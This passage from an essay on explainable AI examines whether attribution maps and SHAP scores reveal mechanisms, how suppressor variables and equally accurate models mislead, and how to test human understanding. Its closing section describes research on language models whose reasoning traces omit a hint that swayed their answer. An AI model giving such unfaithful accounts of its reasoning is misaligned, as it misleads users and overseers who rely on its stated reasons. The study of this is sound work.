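which equals $x_1x_2$ for every rectangle. For a rectangle of 2 by 3, it gives $(25-1)/4=6$. A faithful description of the network's inner workings would report that it squares a sum and a difference. That is true of the network, but it would be an odd theory of area.

Oh and Jin then consider a scientist who happens to have the model whose structure matches nature's. Her explanation is correct, and so is her belief about the phenomenon. But with the other model, she would have had the same evidence and her belief would have been false. They conclude that her belief is true by luck and therefore doesn't count as knowledge.

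This is convincing for claims about inner workings, but many scientific questions can be answered without knowing them. For example, a pharmacologist may only want to know how patients respond to different doses of a drug. If a model has learned the average response to every dose from randomised trials, the pharmacologist can get the answer from its input-output behaviour, whatever happens inside it.

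Even if the pancreas networks predicted perfectly, we couldn't use them to answer questions of that kind, because their inputs are photographs of tissue. Editing fat out of a photograph changes a network's prediction but not the patient's pancreas. A perfect model of the probability of diabetes given an image captures only how images relate to diabetes, so it can't establish whether the fat contributes to diabetes, results from it, or shares a cause with it.

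### Features that only cancel noise

A faithful explanation can also highlight a feature that has no statistical connection to the outcome. This happens with suppressor variables, which a model uses to remove noise from another feature. In 2014, Haufe and colleagues used a two-feature example to warn neuroscientists about suppressor variables, and Hooker and colleagues' artificial data for ROAR also contained them.

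Let $y$ be 1 for a donor with diabetes and −1 for one without, with both equally common. Let $n$ be noise that is independent of $y$ and symmetrical around zero. The two features are

$$x_1=y+n,\qquad x_2=n.$$

For example, $x_1$ might be the brightness of a stain in the islets, which depends on the disease and on how much dye the tissue slice absorbed. The brightness of the surrounding tissue, $x_2$, depends only on the dye. As in Hooker and colleagues' data, the model $x_1-x_2$ is always right. It gives $x_2$ a weight of −1, even though $x_2$ alone can't be used to predict diabetes.

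$x_2$ does help predict diabetes once you know $x_1$, which is why the model needs both features. If the islets have a brightness of 0, the donor has diabetes when $x_2=-1$ and doesn't when $x_2=1$.

For the diabetic donor with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=-1$, the interventional Shapley values are 0 for the islets and 1 for the surrounding tissue, because both features average zero over all donors. The surrounding tissue gets all the credit, although it has nothing to do with the disease. This explanation is faithful to the model, since the islets have average brightness and the output is above average only because the surrounding tissue is dark. Observational Shapley values still give the surrounding tissue half the credit.

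The suppressor can also have a larger absolute weight than the informative feature. If the surrounding tissue picks up only a third of the noise, so that $x_2=n/3$, the best model is $x_1-3x_2$. A reader who ranked the features by absolute weight would put the irrelevant one first.

Haufe and colleagues proposed multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. The variance of $y$ is 1, so if we write $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the noise, the result is

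$$\begin{pmatrix}1+\sigma^2&\sigma^2\\ \sigma^2&\sigma^2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is called the pattern. Each entry is the covariance between one feature and the model's output, so the surrounding tissue correctly gets zero. Neuroscientists use the method on models that decode brain activity. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, which applies it to magnetic recordings, explains that models often assign raw weights to brain sources with no relevant signal, because this cancels noise those sources share with others.

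Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what common explanation methods do with a similar problem. They gave both features normally distributed noise and let the correlation $c$ between the two noise terms vary. The best classifier then has weights in the ratio

$$w_1:w_2=1:-c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise. In one of their settings, with $c=0.8$ and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, this makes the suppressor's weight about as large as the informative feature's.

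Whenever the noise was correlated, the gradient, LIME, integrated gradients and both kinds of SHAP gave the suppressor some credit. Counterfactual explanations changed it too, because the shortest route across the decision boundary alters both features. The suppressor also looked important in a simple deletion test and when the researchers shuffled its values between cases. Several methods gave it zero, including the pattern, a measure called FIRM, plots of the model's average output for each value of a single feature, and a version of Shapley values that divides up the model's $R^2$ instead of its output. All of these use the correlations in the data, whereas methods like the gradient use only the model. (SHAP's observational version also uses the correlations, but it fails because it considers what $x_2$ adds when $x_1$ is already known.)

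Experiments on artificial data have had similar results. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many popular methods performed poorly when suppressors were present. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) built harder tests from images in which shapes like Tetris pieces mark the correct answer, to check for false credit in non-linear problems too. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists the methods known to credit suppressors and treats this as a fault.

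Whether an explanation should mark the surrounding tissue as important depends on the question. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. That requirement is sensible for someone who wants to learn about diabetes, but someone debugging the network needs to know that its output depends on the surrounding tissue, because the model $x_1-x_2$ would fail if a new laboratory stained only the islets.

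The requirement can also exclude features that predict the outcome only in combination. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent coin flips, each 1 or −1, and the outcome is their product. Neither feature alone is associated with the outcome, so neither would count as important, although together they determine it. Wilming and colleagues limit their results to a linear problem and acknowledge that we still need a clear definition for non-linear ones.

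The pattern removes suppressors but leaves confounds. It would give a large value to the laterality markers in the X-rays, for example, because they vary with the networks' predictions. It would also assign importance to an exact copy of $x_1$ that the model ignores.

Measurement error can mislead in a similar way. Suppose damage to the insulin-producing beta cells drives a disease and also causes changes in the nerves. Both measurements track the severity of the disease, but the beta-cell measurement has a noise variance of 0.5 and the nerve measurement only 0.1. If the errors are independent, the best linear model weights each measurement in inverse proportion to its noise variance. The nerves therefore get five times the weight of the beta cells, because they can be measured more precisely under the microscope.

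### Many models with the same accuracy

So far, we have mostly considered one good model at a time, but a dataset usually allows many. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

$$R(\varepsilon)=\{h\in\mathcal H: L(h)\le L(h^*)+\varepsilon\}.$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the class of models, $L$ is the prediction error, $h^*$ is the best model in the class and $\varepsilon$ is the extra error we will accept. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime.

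Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the researchers created and audited hundreds of models because randomness in training means the same instructions can produce different models.

With two identical genes, a model can move weight from one to the other without any loss of accuracy. Real features are rarely identical, but they can be close enough for the same thing to happen. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and the outcome equals $x_1$. The model

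$$h=(1-t)x_1+t\,x_2$$

has a mean squared error of $0.02t^2$. If we accept models that account for at least 98% of the variance, $t$ can be anything from 0 to 1, so the set includes models that ignore $x_1$ altogether. If we insist on 99.9%, $t$ can be at most about 0.22, and every remaining model of this form relies mainly on $x_1$.

More data can therefore help, unlike in the case of identical genes, but only if the team has enough to detect such small differences. The pancreas study had 25 test donors, so each was 4% of the sample, and networks that rely on quite different tissue could easily get the same score.

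One accurate model that uses islets is enough to show that diabetes can be predicted from them. The claim that islets contain information the rest of the tissue doesn't is about all equally accurate models, so a single one that ignores the islets refutes it. Training ten networks from different random seeds is a weak way to look for such a model, since training tends to find similar solutions each time. The team should instead cover the islets in every image with a patch of fixed size and shape and train new networks on the covered images. If these are just as accurate, the islets aren't necessary for the prediction.

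If accuracy falls, the islets do contribute something that the networks couldn't get elsewhere, but it might still be a confound or a correction for noise. Every accurate model in the set may rely on the same shortcut, as the two models in Oh and Jin's second case would if no image showed the lungs.

### How possibly and how actually

Defenders of post-hoc explanations mostly accept that a map doesn't prove a mechanism, but they dispute how much this matters. According to Oh, Emily Sullivan distinguishes the questions of how the model works, how the phenomenon could work, and how the phenomenon does work. An answer to the second question is a how-possibly claim, such as "Fat cells could impair nearby islets by releasing substances that affect them." An answer to the third is a how-actually claim, such as "Fat cells do impair nearby islets in this way."

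Sullivan thinks the main obstacle to understanding nature with a neural network is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Scientists don't need to understand every weight in the network. By gathering evidence about the link, they can move from a claim about how the phenomenon might work ("how-possibly") to one about how it does work ("how-actually"), and an explanation of the model helps them decide what evidence to look for. The philosopher Carlos Zednik also sees post-hoc methods as a source of possible explanations.

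Oh builds on this position in two ways. First, he describes a cycle in which explanations suggest hypotheses, researchers test them against the world, and the results guide the choice of the next explanation. A map has scientific value as part of this cycle. Second, he argues that an explanation doesn't have to be completely true, because a fully accurate account of a large network would be as hard to follow as the network itself. Any usable account has to simplify, and scientists have always used simplified models. Oh calls his standard "bounded factivity", which is truth within limits that the researcher openly states.

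The comparison with ordinary scientific models is only partly fair. A physicist who ignores air resistance knows what she has left out and can estimate how much it would change the answer, but someone with a saliency map usually can't do either. Oh admits that he hasn't made bounded factivity measurable, and asks what bounds would be sufficient. Without an answer, a researcher can call any explanation an idealisation.

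Oh's main example is the pancreas study, whose best-performing network relied on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures rather than beta cells. Oh thinks this challenges the traditional emphasis on beta cells, and he counts it among the study's "genuine contributions to understanding T2D [type 2 diabetes] pathogenesis".

That goes beyond a how-possibly claim. The network would also rely more on nerves than on beta cells if the nerve stain gave a clearer signal, as in the example with measurement error. The finding is a good reason to study nerves in the pancreas, but it is weak evidence of how much beta cells matter. In his later paper with Jin, Oh is more careful and claims only that explanations can support candidate hypotheses with outside corroboration.

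Suggesting a how-possibly claim is not enough to justify an explanation, because anyone can produce such a claim without a neural network, and a misleading map can inspire one as readily as a good map. An explanation should help scientists choose better hypotheses. If 40 of 1,000 genes affect the response to a drug, a laboratory that tests 40 genes at random can expect to find one or two of them. If the top 40 genes in an explanation's ranking include 20 of them, the ranking has saved the laboratory a great deal of work, even though half of its recommendations were wrong.

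Reliability and faithfulness still matter when explanations are used to generate hypotheses, because a faithful explanation of an accurate model should lead to better candidates than an unfaithful explanation of a poor one. Researchers have to measure the size of this advantage in each field. Some hypotheses from trained models have held up in the laboratory, but to estimate the success rate we would also need to know how many failed.

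### Adding causal assumptions

Vinuesa and colleagues argue that explanations combined with causal reasoning can extract mechanisms from a trained network, and they recommend building known physics into the network. If a network can represent only solutions that obey the right causal structure, a faithful explanation of it may also describe nature.

Oh and Jin accept that it might, but they object that the structure came from the researcher. In choosing the design, the researcher had already made a claim about the phenomenon, and that claim needed separate evidence. They add that a constraint specifies the model only to a certain level of detail. For example, a designer can require a model to predict infection through signs in the lungs, which would stop it from using posture. Training still determines how the model recognises those signs, and its method may be nothing like the biology.

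Hamiltonian neural networks, which Vinuesa and colleagues mention among the designs with built-in physics, show how far this objection goes. Consider a weight on a spring, with position $q$ and momentum $p$. The designer assumes that an energy function $H$ governs the motion:

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial p},\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}.$$

The network then learns $H$ from recordings of the weight's motion. The researcher assumed that an energy function exists, so the network did not discover that. But the researcher did not specify how stiff the spring was, or whether it became stiffer when stretched. If the equations are right and the recordings cover enough of the motion, the data determine $H$ up to an added constant. The researcher can then read both properties from a faithful plot of $H$, and this new knowledge comes from the assumption and the data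 together.

Oh and Jin's point about detail still holds. Two networks can represent the same $H$ with completely different weights, and we would learn nothing about springs from an account of what a particular unit does.

The assumption that energy is conserved can also fail visibly. A real spring loses energy to friction, and a network that has to conserve energy can't reproduce oscillations that die away. Its poor predictions would be evidence against the assumption, but good predictions would be weaker evidence for it, since a different assumption might fit just as well.

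This approach is difficult to apply to the pancreas. Physicists had good reasons to believe in conservation of energy long before anyone trained a network, but a team that wanted to build in the causal relation between fat cells and islets would have to decide which affects the other. Each donor provides tissue from only one moment, and if the two measurements are roughly normally distributed and linearly related, a model in which fat cells affect the islets can fit the data as well as one in which the islets affect the fat cells.

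## Why an explanation feels like understanding, and how to test the reader

People who study a saliency map of the pancreas form a belief about the network, diabetes, or both. They also get a sense of how well they understand what they saw. Researchers can measure that sense simply by asking, but it is a poor guide to what people have understood.

### How well do you know a zipper?

Rozenblit and Keil showed this in 2002 with everyday devices. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. The researchers used examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding to teach participants to rate their own understanding on a seven-point scale. Participants then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, including zippers and can openers. For four of these, they had to write a step-by-step causal explanation. They then tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism,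 read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

People rated their understanding of how devices work higher before they tried to explain them than afterwards. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Keil (2003) writes in a review that people were greatly surprised by their own ignorance. The effect was much weaker for facts (such as capital cities) and for film plots, and absent for procedures such as baking a cake, so general overconfidence doesn't explain it. Mills and Keil (2004) also found the illusion for mechanical devices in children in second and fourth grade.

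One proposed cause is that people may mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*. Everyday English encourages the mistake because people use the same question for both. Someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Similarly, a scientist who has used SHAP for years knows how to load the model, set the baseline and read the chart, and could easily mistake this for knowing how the model reaches its outputs.

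In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people who tried to explain how a zipper works then reported knowing less about how snow forms, as well as about zippers. They can't have found a gap in their knowledge of snow by thinking about zippers, so at least part of the drop must come from something more general, perhaps modesty after a hard question. The paper's three preregistered studies cast doubt on what researchers had assumed for two decades, that people lower their ratings because trying to explain something shows them the gaps in their knowledge of it.

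Suppose pathologists rate their understanding of a network at 5, try to describe how it works, and then rate it at 3. The drop suggests that the 5 was too high, but it doesn't measure how much they failed to understand, because a question about something unrelated, such as zippers, might have caused part of the drop. Researchers can measure that only by asking questions that have right answers.

### What makes an explanation satisfying

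The philosopher J. D. Trout has argued that the sense of understanding is poor evidence of understanding. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites him for the point that satisfaction with an explanation often has little to do with its accuracy. According to the paper, people prefer explanations that are longer, give more causes, or add an empty label for the phenomenon. They also like explanations in terms of purpose, even for natural phenomena that have none.

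The best-known experiments on this are in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008). Participants read descriptions of psychological findings and rated an explanation of each. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less. The bad one only repeated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions of each explanation also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which did not help explain the finding.

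The 81 novices, 22 students taking a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts all rated the good explanations above the bad ones. Adding the irrelevant brain scans raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations, but not the experts'. The experts rated the good explanations lower when the scans were included.

Later work has mostly confirmed the effect but suggests it is smaller. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among laypeople. The paper's own two studies gave different results. In the first, 887 students in Göttingen lectures over more than a decade each rated one version of the explanation above on a scale from −2 to 2. The brain scans lowered the average rating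 of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed that of the bad one, from −0.04 to 0.07. This was a teaching exercise with one example, and the results varied a lot from year to year. In the second, a preregistered online study with 430 participants and 18 examples, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. Good explanations were rated higher than bad ones at every level of expertise, but by surprisingly little.

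Evidence from neuroscience suggests that heat maps don't persuade people by their looks. In *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* (2015), Farah and Hook found little support for the claim that brain images are unduly persuasive, and *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists several failed attempts to replicate the original finding. The length of an explanation may matter more. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* reports that people found longer explanations more satisfying, although Väth and colleagues cite studies in which length alone didn't explain the appeal of the neuroscience.

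These experiments did not use attribution maps, but they show that people can rate an explanation more highly because of material that explains nothing, so ratings cannot be used to measure understanding. They also suggest that experts are harder to mislead in this way, at least within their own field. Neuroscientists can tell when a mention of the frontal lobe adds nothing to an explanation. But when a pathologist sees a SHAP score of 0.137 for fat cells, the score is what needs scrutiny, and the pathologist is often an expert on fat cells but not on SHAP.

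### Scientists as readers

Philosophers have suspected for some time that scientists, like everyone else, overestimate how well they understand things. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), Ylikoski argues from Keil's experiments that we should take this possibility seriously. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) go further in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* and claim that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do.

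One of their examples is Isaac Newton, who was asked in the 1690s which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. He calculated the answer correctly, then added a verbal explanation of why it was right. The explanation was wrong, and would have given wrong answers on slightly different versions of the problem. Nobody could have discovered the error from the original problem, because the calculation and the explanation agreed there.

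Shiffrin and colleagues think that mathematical and computer models strengthen the illusion, because people take a model's successful predictions as a sign that they know the cause. They also observe that people tend to stop searching for a better explanation once they have a plausible one. If that is right, a saliency map that highlights the islets does harm partly by stopping people from looking elsewhere. But their paper is an essay that argues from historical cases and well-known confusions in statistics, and they admit that it is hard to say whether scientists know when their understanding is an illusion.

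Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that scientific explanations are always incomplete, and asks whether that means scientists generally suffer from illusions. A scientist who treats every explanation as provisional can know a partial account without mistaking it for a full one. To expose the illusion when it does occur, Heck recommends preregistration and formal models, because both force people to commit to a prediction that can fail. Heck's correction seems fair, since an incomplete explanation misleads only readers who think it is complete. It also makes the dispute easier to settle, because we can ask readers what they think an explanation covers and check whether they are right.

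Few experiments have done this with practising scientists who use explanations of models, so the nearest evidence is indirect. Researchers have found the illusion of explanatory depth in expert adults as well as novices, and some of Krishna and colleagues' participants chose between conflicting explanations by intuition. There is also some evidence that domain experts can be far too confident about explanation methods they helped design.

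### Messeri and Crockett's three illusions

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) is the most widely discussed warning about false understanding from AI in science. Messeri and Crockett read recent papers on what AI could do for science and sorted the hopes into four roles: digesting the literature, standing in for data that are hard to collect, analysing data that are too complex for people, and judging other scientists' work. Post-hoc explanations belong mostly to the third role. Messeri and Crockett don't oppose using AI in research, but they argue that scientists who trust it as a partner become prone to three illusions.

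The first is the illusion of explanatory depth. In their example, a scientist has a model that predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy, and she therefore believes she understands the phenomenon more deeply than she does. An explanation of the model could make this worse by giving her something to say when a colleague asks why the model works.

The illusion of exploratory breadth affects a whole field. If many teams adopt the same tools, they may come to believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only the ones those tools can test. The pancreas study illustrates this, though Messeri and Crockett don't discuss it. Its networks received stained sections from the pancreas, so their maps could highlight nerves, fat or islets, but not the liver, a patient's diet or anything that happened ten years before surgery. A reader who sees a ranking of tissue structures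 can forget that it couldn't have included these other candidates.

The third is the illusion of objectivity, in which scientists believe that an AI tool has no standpoint or can represent every standpoint. But people make dozens or even hundreds of decisions when they assemble the data and design the training, and these decisions are no longer visible once the tool works. For an attribution map, they include the choice of stains and of a black baseline.

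The evidence for the three is uneven. For the first, Messeri and Crockett cite several kinds of experiment. In one, people who were told that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better themselves, although they had learned nothing about how it worked. Other studies found that people overestimate their knowledge after searching the internet for explanations, and that students do so after answering test questions with help from AI. Messeri and Crockett also cite a 2021 experiment by Chromik and colleagues as evidence that the illusion makes people overestimate how well they understand AI systems themselves. For trust, they point to experiments in which people relied on AI more when a task seemed objective, required deliberation or was difficult, all of which are true of research.

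These findings are real, but few of the participants were scientists at work. Messeri and Crockett list as an open question whether expertise in a field protects people from illusions about it. The neuroscience experiments suggest that it sometimes does.

They "anticipate" the other two illusions if AI tools spread, and they argue partly from a precedent. When psychologists moved their studies online, they used more questionnaires about people's own behaviour and observed behaviour directly less often, because questionnaires are easier to put on a web page. The precedent shows that a convenient method can change which questions scientists ask, but it doesn't establish that they fail to notice the change.

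Shiffrin and colleagues cite Messeri and Crockett with approval but treat the problem as much older than AI. Messeri and Crockett partly agree, writing that the first illusion isn't unique to AI. But they insist that better technology won't cure any of the three illusions. This is convincing for the first, because if successful predictions create the feeling of understanding, a more accurate model should create more of it.

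### How many papers test their explanations on people

A claim that a method makes models understandable is a claim about readers. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) measured how often researchers check such claims. They searched Scopus, a large database of scientific publications, and found 18,254 papers and preprints on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had titles or abstracts with terms that suggested a test on people. The team read the 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers, had tested their method on people. Another 109 had not, and 16 were off topic.

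The true share is almost certainly higher. The search looked for a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so the search would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Many of the 18,254 papers may also have made no claim about readers, because they only applied an existing method to a dataset. Suh and colleagues answer that even if the search had missed nine tests out of ten, the share would still be only 7%. But one of the earlier surveys they cite, which covered 300 papers from leading conferences, found that about one in five had evaluated its method with users. Another found 8 out of 25. These surveys used smaller and more selective samples, but the researchers didn't rely on a phrase in the abstract.

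So the headline figure is a lower bound, and perhaps a very loose one. The problems with the 128 tests are more damaging. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part. Many used college students to evaluate explanations meant for doctors or pilots, and others had only two or three experts. Many asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously bad explanation, such as one with grammatical errors. The experiments on zippers and brain scans showed that people's belief that a method is explainable is very weak evidence that they understand it.

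Suh and colleagues also report why the other 109 papers had no test. Some claimed their models were explainable by design. Others compared their explanations with labels people had supplied earlier, which measures agreement with those people but not whether any reader would understand the result.

### Predicting what the model will do

Researchers can give readers a task that requires understanding instead of asking them how much they understand. In forward simulation, people predict the model's decision. In counterfactual simulation, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also defines, they see an input with the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for a changed version of that input. Newton's explanation of the dice would have failed a counterfactual simulation test.

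In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal ran both kinds of test with five explanation methods, on text and tabular data. They found clear improvements in only two cases. LIME helped people predict models of tabular data, and a method that explains a case by comparing it with typical examples helped in the counterfactual test. People also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not appear to predict which explanations helped.

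Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger experiment on attribution maps, with 1,150 participants and three realistic situations. How much a given method helped people understand the model varied widely between situations. A good result in one setting is therefore weak evidence that the method will help in another, and a team that wants to know whether its maps help pathologists will have to test them with pathologists examining tissue images.

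Simulation tests are easy to get wrong, partly because an explanation can give away the answer. Suppose a network's average output is 0.40 and the SHAP chart for a new donor shows +0.30 for fat, +0.15 for islets and −0.05 for nerves. Anyone who adds the scores to the average will get the network's exact output, 0.80, without knowing anything about how the network works. But the chart may not help the same person predict what the network would do if the donor had slightly less fat.

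Explanations can also leak the model's answer in a subtler way. In Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment, the random highlights look sensible only when the model is right. With two possible answers, a reader who knows the correct one can predict the model's answer every time, by choosing the correct answer when the highlights look sensible and the other when they don't. Showing people explanations for one set of cases and then testing them on new cases without any explanation prevents both leaks.

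Another problem is that good models are usually right. If a network is correct for 90% of donors, someone who can diagnose every donor correctly will predict its output 90% of the time, even if they have never heard of the network. The test therefore needs many cases in which the network was wrong. Write $r_1$ for the share of correct predictions on cases the network got right, and $r_0$ for the share on cases it got wrong. The average

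$$\frac{r_1+r_0}{2}$$

is ½ for the perfect diagnostician who ignores the network, because $r_1=1$ and $r_0=0$. It rises above that only if the reader knows something about when the network fails.

Tests on people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models as readers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that such simulators can bypass the explanations. A language model that can do the task itself may predict the output from the input alone, like the perfect diagnostician. Researchers should at least run the same simulator without explanations and count only the improvement with them. Even then, the result applies only to that language model, and a pathologist might learn more or less from the same map.

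A high score from people also shows only that they can predict the network on the kind of cases in the test. A low score is harder to interpret, because the map may be unfaithful, people may have misread it, or it may be faithful to a network so irregular that a few explanations can't convey how it behaves elsewhere. The faithfulness tests in earlier sections help to separate the first possibility from the other two.

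### Planted faults and placebo maps

A more practical test is whether an explanation helps people notice that something is wrong. The researcher trains some networks to rely on a known shortcut, such as a hospital tag, and others to ignore it, then asks readers which ones they would reject. Both kinds are necessary because readers may reject sound networks almost as often as faulty ones. If they reject 70% of the faulty networks after seeing the maps, but also 65% of the sound ones, the maps have made them suspicious in general and have hardly helped them find the fault.

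In Adebayo and colleagues' study of dog classifiers, explanations lowered unsuspecting people's ratings of a model that relied on a shortcut. This drop is evidence that people detected the problem only to the extent that it exceeds the drop in ratings of a normal model. Readers' confidence is also worth recording, because in the TCAV paper's experiment with captions, people's confidence did not indicate whether they were right.

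Even a well-designed test does not show why an explanation helped. People who receive a map may look at the image for longer, or try harder because the task seems more scientific. Drug trials deal with this problem by giving one group a placebo. A placebo explanation should look as convincing as the real one and take as long to read, but contain no information about the model. A baseline full of grammatical errors, which Suh and colleagues criticize, fails as a placebo because people can see which explanation they are supposed to prefer.

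A network with random weights is the obvious source of placebo saliency maps. It doesn't suit guided backpropagation, because the placebo could be identical to the real map, as it was for the X-ray of a child's hand. If such maps help people at all, the help can't come from anything the network learned. A map from another donor is a worse choice, since it might highlight empty glass. For the pancreas, a network trained on shuffled diagnoses would probably be the best source. Its maps should look reasonable but contain no information about how the real network recognises diabetes.

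Suppose a team divides pathologists into three groups, shows each group the same donors, and then tests everybody on new donors without any maps. These results are invented, to show how to read such an experiment:

| What the group saw while learning | Average self-rating of understanding, 1 to 7 | Correct predictions of the network's output |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue only | 3.1 | 55% |
| Tissue with placebo maps | 4.8 | 56% |
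| Tissue with real maps | 4.9 | 68% |

The pathologists who saw the real maps learned something from them, since their predictions improved by 12 percentage points over the placebo group's. But their sense of understanding rose by 1.8 points, and the placebo maps alone produced a rise of 1.7. If the team had only asked the pathologists how well they understood the network, it would have concluded that the two kinds of map were about equally good. Without the placebo group, it might have credited the real maps with the whole rise in the sense of understanding.

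The number of readers matters more than the number of questions. With 200 answers in each group, the difference of 12 points is about 2.5 standard errors, provided the answers are independent. Answers from one person aren't, because some people are better at the task. If each person gives $m$ answers and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With $\rho=0.1$, if 10 pathologists per group answer 20 questions each, the factor is 2.9 and the difference shrinks to about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. If 40 pathologists per group answer 5 questions each, the factor is 1.4 and the difference is about 2.1 standard errors. A test with two or three experts can reveal that a map confuses them, but it can't show that the map would help others.

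So far, the test covers only the reader's understanding of the network. The team can also test whether readers draw unwarranted conclusions about the disease by asking them to judge statements, with "cannot be determined from the map" as one of the possible answers. A statement about the network, such as "Covering the fat cells in this image would lower the network's output", can be checked by covering the cells. But "Removing the fat cells would lower the patient's risk" is about the patient, so the correct answer is "cannot be determined from the map". Comparing the share of readers who agree with this second statement in the groups with and without maps directly measures how much false understanding of the disease the maps caused.

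## Explanations written as human-like narratives

Readers of an attribution map may infer that removing fat cells would lower a patient's risk, though the map doesn't show this. A narrative explanation, written in connected prose, can include that claim explicitly, and a language model can write such an explanation in seconds.

Narrative explanations include two kinds of text. In the first, a language model turns another model's attribution scores into a paragraph, which anyone with the scores can check against them. In the second, a language model justifies its own answer, and readers usually have nothing to check the justification against.

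### Turning three scores into a story

Suppose a neural network forecasts the daily flow of a mountain river from the amount of snow in the hills, the past week's average temperature and yesterday's rainfall. Its average forecast is 40 cubic metres per second. For one day in May it forecasts 70. The SHAP scores are +18 for snow, +15 for temperature and −3 for rainfall, which add up to the difference of 30. A language model that receives only these numbers might write:

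> The model forecasts a high flow of 70 cubic metres per second. Deep snow added 18 to the forecast, and a warm week added 15 by melting it. Rain took off 3, because the dry soil absorbed it. A cold spell would bring the river down again.

| Part of the paragraph | Do the scores support it? |
|---|---|
| The forecast is 70 | Yes, 40 + 30 |
| Snow added 18, temperature added 15, rain took off 3 | Yes, compared with an average day |
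| The snow was deep and the week was warm | No, this needs the input values |
| The warmth acted by melting the snow | No, the writer added it |
| The dry soil absorbed the rain | No, the writer added it |
| A cold spell would bring the river down | No, the writer added it |

The clause about dry soil is probably wrong. A score of −3 means yesterday's rainfall led to a lower forecast than typical rainfall would have. The most likely reason is that it hardly rained, so there was little for the soil to absorb.

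The clause about melting is harder to doubt because warm weather does melt snow and fill rivers, but the network may use temperature differently. Warm weeks come in late spring, when this river is usually high, so the network could be using warmth as a sign of the season. A hydrologist can test this by rerunning the network with no snow. If a warm week raises the forecast as much on bare ground as on deep snow, the network isn't using temperature to represent melting. The three scores don't show how the network uses temperature, so the language model could only have got the clause from what it had learned about rivers in general.

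The last sentence mixes two claims. One is that the network would forecast a lower flow after a cold week, which takes one more run to check. The other is about the river itself, and running the network cannot establish it.

The team can find out how much of the story depends on the scores by changing them and asking the language model for another paragraph. If the team reverses the sign of the temperature score, the model may well write that the warm week lowered the flow through evaporation. If hydrologists find the two paragraphs equally convincing, their approval doesn't depend on how the network behaves.

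*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier attempts to write such stories. One is *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024), in which one language model writes a narrative from SHAP scores and another grades it for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. The narratives were generally good, especially in accuracy and completeness. But a narrative can report every score correctly and still add a claim that isn't in the scores, such as the clause about melting, so a grader has to look for additions as well as errors.

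The other is *Tell Me a Story!* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2025). General users found the stories more convincing than the bare explanation in 93% of cases for SHAP and 90% for counterfactual explanations. Their measured understanding of the model's reasoning also tended to be much better with a story than with SHAP output. So prose can help people read scores they would otherwise misread or ignore. The 93% is not evidence of this, though, because the clauses the writer added may be partly what convinced people.

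### When a model explains its own answer

A language model generates text one word or part of a word at a time, based on the text so far. If a user asks why it gave an answer, it generates the explanation the same way, and nothing requires the stated reason to be the one that produced the answer. Training rewards replies that people like, which include reasons that make sense.

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A trace is more likely to reflect the real reason than an explanation written after the answer, because the answer can depend on the trace. But the trace can still leave out something that influenced the answer.

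Researchers test for such omissions by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint in the prompt that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Some answers would have switched anyway, so researchers need to correct the count. Suppose 30 of 100 answers switch to the hinted option, but 5 would have done so on a second try without the hint. The hint then accounts for about 25 switches. If the explanations for 10 of those switches mention the hint, the disclosure rate is 40%.

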